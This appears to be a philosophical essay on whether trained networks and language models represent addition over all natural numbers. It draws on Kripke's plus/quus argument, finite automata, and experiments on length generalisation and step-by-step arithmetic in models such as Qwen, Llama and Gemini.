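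The hardware adder is a problem for this view. It handles 65,536 pairs with eight columns of simple gates, which is also a compact rule in place of a table, yet few people would credit it with understanding. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that the network discovered its procedure, whereas engineers supplied the adder's. But then understanding depends partly on how the network got its circuit, since a new network given a copy of the finished weights would have the same circuit without having discovered anything. Beckmann and Queloz also accept that the understanding is fixed once training ends, so the network couldn't work out addition modulo 59 when faced with it.

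The table gives the verdicts of all six accounts.

| Account | Network at 113 | Single-token sums up to 999 | Llama's month sums | 8-bit adder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a structure | Remainders, or anything else arranged in the same cycle | Tie between integers and every modulus from 1000 up | Tie between integers and remainders modulo 100 | Remainders modulo 256 |
| Using the match | Remainders | Open until someone tests larger sums | Integers from 2 to 36 | Depends on the parts that read its output |
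| Function from history | Remainders | Tie | Probably integers | Whatever its designers intended |
| Mathematical content | Addition modulo 113 | Whichever function best predicts larger sums | Integer addition, with months as a gloss | Modular or ordinary addition, depending on what needs explaining |
| Indeterminate computation | Addition modulo 113 under the researchers' labels | Open, and dependent on labels even after a test | Depends on the layers that read the state | Several functions at once |
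| Finite table | About 3,830 sums | The sums in its training set | The sums in its training text | At most its 65,536 sums |

An experiment could change some of these verdicts. Suppose someone tested the network that learned sums up to 999 on many larger sums, and every answer was 1000 too low. On the accounts that depend on matching, use or prediction, the network would then represent remainders modulo 1000. The historical account would still leave the two readings tied, because the test adds nothing to the training record. Someone who holds that account would have learned how the network works, but not whether 300 is a wrong answer to 600 + 700.

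## Deciding whether a finite system can represent all the natural numbers

Someone could test the network that learned sums up to 999 on larger sums, but there would always be larger sums left to test. A ten-year-old has also added only finitely many pairs of numbers, yet we say that she knows how to add any two natural numbers. If a finite record of sums were enough reason to deny that a network represents the natural numbers, we would have to deny that the child does too.

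Saul Kripke turned this observation into an argument about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He offered it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke", a phrase quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*.

### Plus and quus

Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen describes a version of quus that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5.

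Her past sums fit both functions. She might say she was following a method, such as counting out two heaps, pushing them together and counting the result. But the sceptic can raise the same doubt about "count", since she has only counted heaps up to a certain size. Any explanation of a word uses other words, which she has also used only finitely many times.

The numbers 57 and 5 are arbitrary. Her record also fits the same function with any higher threshold, and addition modulo any number larger than the largest sum she has done. Kripke accepts that 68 + 57 is 125 and asks what fact about her makes "plus" stand for addition.

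Kripke argues that her dispositions don't settle what she means, even though she would have said 125 if anyone had asked. Dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions fixed what people mean, someone who regularly forgets to carry would be giving correct answers to some other operation. By the same reasoning, GPT-J's sums that come out 10 too low would not be errors.

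### Whether an adding machine helps

An adding machine may seem to embody addition without raising doubts about meaning. Kripke discussed this idea in a footnote to the book and in lectures in 1984. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes one of those lectures from a transcript. The lecture is about functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a running computer program.

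A program can cover all numbers, but a physical machine has limited memory and eventually breaks down. Burgess illustrates the problem with "nultiplication", which gives the ordinary product of numbers below some enormous limit and 0 for larger ones. If the limit is high enough, the behavior of every calculator anyone ever builds fits both multiplication and nultiplication.

Kripke argues that malfunctioning isn't a physical property of a machine, because a machine malfunctions only relative to the program it is supposed to run. Burgess considers this the most important point in the lecture. A calculator that returns 0 for a huge product is malfunctioning if it is a multiplier and working properly if it is a nultiplier. So we can't establish that it is a multiplier by saying it would give the true product if it had enough memory and nothing went wrong. We have to know which program it runs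 before we can decide what to idealise away.

We can ask a calculator's designers what they intended it to represent, but we have no designer to ask about the brain. A trained network is somewhere in between, since people choose its training data and procedure but not the resulting circuit.

Appealing to "enough memory" has the same problem, because we would also have to specify how the system uses that memory. More memory would help an 8-bit adder compute 200 + 100 only if it stored the carry that the adder now drops. To handle 113, the network would need a new token, and choosing where to place that token on the circles amounts to choosing the network's arithmetic.

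Stabler (1987) defends the idealisation in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, arguing that the usual account of physical computation needs only a small addition to escape Kripke's criticisms, and that the result isn't circular. One way to fill in such an account is to list normal operating conditions in physical terms, such as a steady voltage and no broken wires, without mentioning addition, and then work out what the laws of physics imply under those conditions. For a circuit that adds digits and passes on a carry, the laws imply that it outputs the ordinary sum however many digits it receives.

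Critics reply that we choose the condition "no broken wires" only because we already think of the circuit as an adder. A cut wire is also a physical condition, and under it the physical laws imply a different function. But engineers assume much the same conditions for circuits that do quite different jobs, so the conditions aren't tailored to addition. This seems to me a fairly good answer for electronics, where the parts have known specifications. It helps less with a trained network, because nobody has a list of the conditions under which its circuits work normally.

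### Purposes that come from history

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, looks for the standard of correctness in evolutionary history. A male hoverfly chasing a female follows a rule that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. A bent version of this rule is the same except that it requires him to destroy himself if the speed falls within a small range that no hoverfly has ever encountered.

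Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote Millikan's conclusion that following this "quoverfly rule" isn't a biological purpose of hoverflies. The rule fits every past success, but the hoverflies' ancestors didn't catch females as a result of conforming to it. Similarly, quus fits our predecessors' sums but doesn't explain why adding was useful to them.

Millikan's purposes can't all be intentions that someone has in mind. The course handout *Response to Kripke* (2020) explains that carrying out an intention is itself a purposeful activity, so requiring every purpose to be represented first would lead to an infinite regress. Evolution can supply purposes that nobody represents.

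The weak point is the claim about what explains the ancestors' success. The bent rule implies the same behaviour as the straight one in every past encounter, so preferring the straight one requires a principle such as leaving out clauses that never made a difference. That principle is sensible, but it makes the choice depend heavily on simplicity as well as history.

Simplicity also depends on the mechanism. If we write addition modulo 1111 as "add, then subtract 1111 if the total is too large", the second step is unnecessary for a network whose training sums stop at 999. But if the network adds angles on a circle, the wraparound happens automatically, and ordinary addition needs extra machinery. Millikan's approach might therefore let us choose between the two kinds of addition for such a network, but only after someone has worked out how the network adds.

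According to the lecture notes, Millikan and Kripke agree that what makes us mean plus lies outside us. Kripke's solution is that a community counts someone as meaning plus if her answers generally agree with theirs and she accepts correction. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, by Barman, Naim and Asher, argues that this fits speakers better than models, because other people continually correct a speaker, while a model under test only has its answers compared with a fixed set. The contrast is only partial, because developers can train later models on corrected answers.

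### Building long sums from short steps

Jared Warren defended the appeal to dispositions in a 2020 paper. Nobody is disposed to answer a sum with a trillion digits in one go, but many people are disposed to add two digits and a carry, write down a digit, and then do the same in the next column to the left. On Warren's view, these small dispositions make up a disposition to add, and none of them has to cover an enormous number.

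Sprevak makes a related proposal about language. If we could solve Kripke's problem for some of our words, we could use the Church–Turing thesis to extend the solution to the rest, provided that language is computable. The thesis says that a simple kind of idealised computer can carry out any mechanical procedure.

A machine needs few internal states to repeat the column step. Kripke explained in his lecture that finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states, can add but can't multiply. Adding takes two states, "carry" and "no carry". To add 68 and 57, the machine reads 8 and 7, writes 5 and goes into the carry state. It then reads 6 and 5, adds the carry to get 12, writes 2 and stays in the carry state. With no digits left, it writes 1, giving 125. Two states are enough even for a million digits, because the digits are on paper and not in the machine.

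However, a machine with a fixed number of states cannot multiply numbers of every length if it reads both numbers from the right and writes one digit of the answer at each step. For example, a 1 followed by n zeros, multiplied by itself, is a 1 followed by 2n zeros. After the machine reads the two 1s, it has to write n − 1 more zeros and then a 1, while reading only zeros. It can time this only by passing through n different states, so a machine with 1,000 states fails by the time n is 1,001.

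A serial adder is directly relevant to the claim that a finite network can't represent all the natural numbers because it has finitely many states. The adder has only two states, but it can add numbers of any length as long as someone supplies the digits.

Having few states also rules out many of the sceptic's functions. To add correctly for a billion columns and then start writing 5s, a machine would need enough states to count the columns. By a standard result, if two such machines with k and m states ever give different outputs, they do so on some input of at most k + m − 1 steps. An adder has two states, so if we know that another such machine also has two and correctly adds every pair of numbers up to 999, it adds correctly at every length. The sceptic can still ask why we assume the machine will keep obeying the same laws, but this assumes much less than an endless list of sums would.

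A clock circuit adds the angles of two whole numbers once and gives an answer, so it has no column step to repeat. Only the whole sum can be repeated, for instance by adding 1 to each answer in turn, and with modulus 113 this leads from 112 back to 0. On Warren's approach, the network therefore represents modular arithmetic. A network that adds remainders column by column and passes on a carry does have a repeatable step, although each column by itself is modular.

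The helix isn't an exception, even though its line has a position for every number if we ignore noise. Each number token in GPT-J has its own learned embedding, and nothing in the model computes one number's position from the previous number's. The model's input states also jump after 99, although the helix formula continues.

One objection to Warren is that people make mistakes at each step. If someone adding two numbers has a 0.1% chance of error in each column, the answer is correct about 90% of the time for 100 digits, 37% for 1,000, and less than 0.01% for 10,000. However, if the errors are independent slips in the carry, the correct sum is still more likely than any other single answer at every length, so we can identify addition from what the person does without first assuming that the other answers are mistakes. This argument doesn't work for systematic errors.

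Critics raise a harder objection to Warren's account, which counts only dispositions under suitable conditions. They ask why those dispositions should determine what someone means, rather than her dispositions when she is tired or in a hurry. If the answer is that she adds correctly under suitable conditions, the account assumes what it was supposed to explain.

### How children get past the numbers they have counted

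Children have to acquire the repeatable step, and their evidence for it is finite. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield objected that inferring the later number words from the first few is compatible with a count that starts over. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence replied in 2008 that if children begin with suitable representations of small numbers, the inference is sound and leads to the larger numbers without additional principles. They said the objection seems to work only because it treats children's early concepts as radically indeterminate.

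Rips and his colleagues replied in the same year that even if "one", "two" and "three" had definite meanings, the inference would still leave the meanings of later words open. "Ten", for example, might apply to collections of 10, 20, 30 and so on. They argued that ruling this out requires assuming the very constraints that the inference was supposed to produce.

A child who counts objects gets evidence that the numbers don't form a short cycle, which she wouldn't get from reciting number words. Adding an object to a collection of nine never leaves a single object, whereas a list of words can easily start again. Her evidence covers only collections she has actually met, though. The small network with modulus 113 has only symbols, so a reply like Margolis and Laurence's can't be made for it.

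*Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman, 2012) uses a computer model to show how a learner could prefer ordinary counting to modular counting. The model's hypotheses are small programs. The ordinary counting program returns "one" for a single object. For a larger set, it removes an object, finds the word for what is left and returns the next word. A modular program needs another clause, for example to go back to "one" after "five". The model favors programs that fit the data and, other things being equal, shorter ones.

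Hearing "six" for six objects rules out a program that restarts after "five". But a program that restarts after a number larger than any in the data fits every example as well as ordinary counting does, and is less probable only because it is longer. If it starts out a thousand times less probable than ordinary counting, it is still a thousand times less probable after a million examples that fit both. So there is good reason to favor ordinary counting, but the examples never rule out every program that restarts.

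Which program is shorter depends on the operations the learner starts with. If adding angles were a basic operation, the cycle would need no additional clause. A network that learns circles easily is closer to that kind of learner than to the one in the 2012 model.

### What happens past the trained length

Barman and his colleagues gave language models a version of Kripke's test. They further trained six existing models on 50,000 sums each, with numbers up to a fixed length, then tested them on longer numbers. They did this once with ordinary text and once with a number code that gave the models extra information about each number's value. For the three smallest models, the version with the number code also had a separate decoder that wrote the answer starting from the ones digit. The table gives the percentage of sums that were entirely correct.

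| Model | Longest training numbers | Text: trained lengths | Text: 1–2 digits longer | Text: 3–4 digits longer | Number code: trained lengths | Number code: 1–2 digits longer | Number code: 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 59.0 | 1.5 |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 99.3 | 59.3 | 1.5 |
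| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

With the number code, all six models were nearly perfect within the trained lengths and much worse just beyond them. With ordinary text, only three were nearly perfect even within the trained lengths. GPT-2's drop from 30% to 0% is little evidence about whether it learned a rule, because it hadn't learned to add six-digit numbers reliably.

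The pattern looks a lot like quus, with sums up to 15 digits and something else beyond that. A transformer could end up this way because it receives information about the position of each token, so it can learn steps that work only at the positions it has seen. The two-state machine can't tell the third column from the thirtieth. When Barman and colleagues instead labelled each digit in Qwen3-0.6B with its column, accuracy at 3 to 4 extra digits rose to 34.2%. The labels only help the model line up the digits and contain no procedure for carrying.

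A readable circle code wasn't enough for the model to add longer numbers accurately. In Llama-3.2-1B, a probe could read the last digit of the sum 12.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, close to the 10% expected by chance, and 84.8% of the time with the number code. The model's accuracy on longer numbers still collapsed. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can't fully determine whether the model lacks the general procedure or has trouble representing longer numerals.

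Models also learn to add in a different order from the column method. According to *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers trained on addition learned the leftmost digit first and then worked towards the ones, although carries go from right to left. A model that learns in this order may still end up with a column procedure, but it can't have got there by learning the ones column first and then repeating the step for the other columns.

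Despite these failures, a transformer can hold a procedure that works beyond its examples. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition mechanism directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but all ten of its official attempts were exact on every test sum up to 30 digits, the longest tested. A version of the larger model trained on the same practice material lost accuracy as the numbers got longer. The agent presumably had the concept of addition before it started, so this result shows that the weights can hold the procedure, but not that training on examples would produce it.

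### Long addition with written-out working

A model that writes out its working can keep the digits and carries in the text, much as the two-state machine keeps its digits on paper. It can then repeat the same step for as long as it has room to write, though sometimes the room runs out before it finishes. When Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote out its reasoning for 20-digit sums, it got none of the 20 problems right, and 19 of its answers reached the 1,536-token limit before giving a result.

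Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested larger models that reason before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The prompts avoided the word "addition" and told the models to split the numbers into lists of digits and work through them by a given method. Accuracy fell smoothly with length in all three. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to small attention errors that build up over the text and cause a wrong digit once their total passes a threshold.

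In their formula, the error can go in q independent directions, and its typical size grows in proportion to the length c. A second parameter, r, sets the noise. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table shows this curve for r = 0.0004, a value chosen for illustration, next to a curve with a fixed, independent chance of error for each digit. The two curves have the same accuracy at 50 digits.

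| Digits | Errors that build up | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 91% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |
| 50 | 63% | 63% |
| 100 | 22% | 40% |
| 200 | 6% | 16% |

Neither curve shows a length at which the rule changes, as we would expect if the models were carrying out a single procedure imperfectly. This is quite different from the sudden drop just past the training length.

When Raju and Netrapalli asked only for the sum, the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they suspect that the model used different methods for different lengths. If so, idealising away the noise would not recover a single procedure.

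Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave models from 2025 and earlier 10,000 sums of numbers with 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answers. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer in every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most mistakes came from shifting one of the numbers by a few places or from carrying wrongly, either by carrying when a column added up to 9 or by not carrying when it added up to 10. These two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

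Treating the answers as attempts at addition with known sources of error explains them much better than treating them as correct values of another function, so calling the mistakes carrying errors doesn't simply assume that the models are adding. The other function would have to depart from the ordinary sum at scattered places that no short rule describes. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which fits the way its tokenizer groups digits, and nothing about addition would favour such lengths.

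The two studies disagree about whether errors are independent. Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors were largely consistent with a fixed, independent chance of failure at each difficult carry. Raju and Netrapalli found that a formula that assumes independent errors fits their data badly. Both could be right, because the first formula counts only the difficult carries and the second covers the whole answer.

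A model's written steps don't always produce its answer. Barman and colleagues gave models a rule for adding one column at a time and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums and 39% of 35-digit sums right, but all the steps were right in only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit answers. It almost always correctly removed the digits it had already added, but its new carry was right only 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had always written the same value. For 55900 + 40560, it gave the correct total, 96460, although its written steps led to 100000. It evidently got the sum some other way, so its written steps aren't evidence that it followed the rule.

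The written carries do matter for some models. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied three training stages of Olmo-3-7B on sums of two, four and six digits. After the last stage, which rewarded correct answers, blocking the model's access to written statements about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking random passages did. The two earlier versions also answered better when Dalton gave them working written by the final version.

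Probes could read the carries inside the network, but swapping them between problems changed the answer in exactly the predicted way in at most 12.5% of cases. The evidence that this model uses the carry in its text is therefore stronger than the evidence that it uses the one in its activations. If anything here has a repeatable column step, it may be the model together with the text it writes, just as many people can add long numbers only with pencil and paper.

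### Stating the axioms

A system can represent all the natural numbers without a separate state for each one. The sentence "every number has a successor" is about all of them, and Dedekind's four conditions take only a few lines. A language model can write them down and reason from them. For example, it can conclude that 112 + 1 isn't 0, because 112 + 1 is the successor of 112 and 0 isn't the successor of anything. A clock circuit can't express "every" or "not", and only scores candidate answers to a sum.

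Barman and colleagues propose that models could arrive at such statements by abstraction, starting from facts like "1 is the successor of 0" and "2 is the successor of 1" and replacing the numbers with variables. They haven't built a system that does this.

No list of axioms in first-order logic, which allows statements about all numbers but not about all sets of numbers, can capture the condition that repeated steps from 0 reach every number. Suppose we add a new name c to the axioms, along with the statements that c isn't 0, isn't 1, isn't 2 and so on. Any finite selection of these statements is true of the ordinary numbers if c is large enough. By a theorem of logic called compactness, some structure then makes all of them true at once, and it contains an element that no number of steps from 0 reaches. The other three conditions still exclude every cycle and every initial segment, so the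 axioms are enough to decide between the three candidate arithmetics.

Kripke's sceptic can fairly ask what makes the model's word "successor" mean successor, since the model, like any mathematician, has used the word only finitely many times. But reinterpreting the axioms also means reinterpreting words such as "every" and "not", and the sceptic's alternative would have to fit the model's use of those words in all its other reasoning.

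A more practical worry is that the model has only memorised the text of the axioms. One could test this by leaving out one condition and asking for a structure that satisfies the other three. Without closure, the initial segment is again an answer, and without start, the cycle is. If different numbers may share a successor, 0 can lead to 1, 1 to 2, and 2 back to 1. Without reachability, one can add two extra elements that are each other's successors. If the model gave such answers for unfamiliar wordings, it would be using the conditions, not just repeating them.

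Being able to state a rule doesn't guarantee being able to apply it. In another of Barman and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 school word problems. It then applied the formula correctly to a new problem with the same structure in 181 of those 191 cases when the quantities were ordinary, but in only 90 when the largest quantity had 13 digits. The two-state adder, by contrast, can add numbers of any length but can't state anything about them.

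A language model could state the axioms of arithmetic correctly and still add with a circuit that wraps around at 100. Its ability to reason about all the natural numbers wouldn't by itself make its internal state for 14 a representation of a natural number, because the reasoning might not use that state. To find out, one could patch the state for 14 into a prompt that asks for a proof about "this number" and see whether the proof is about 14, 114, or neither.
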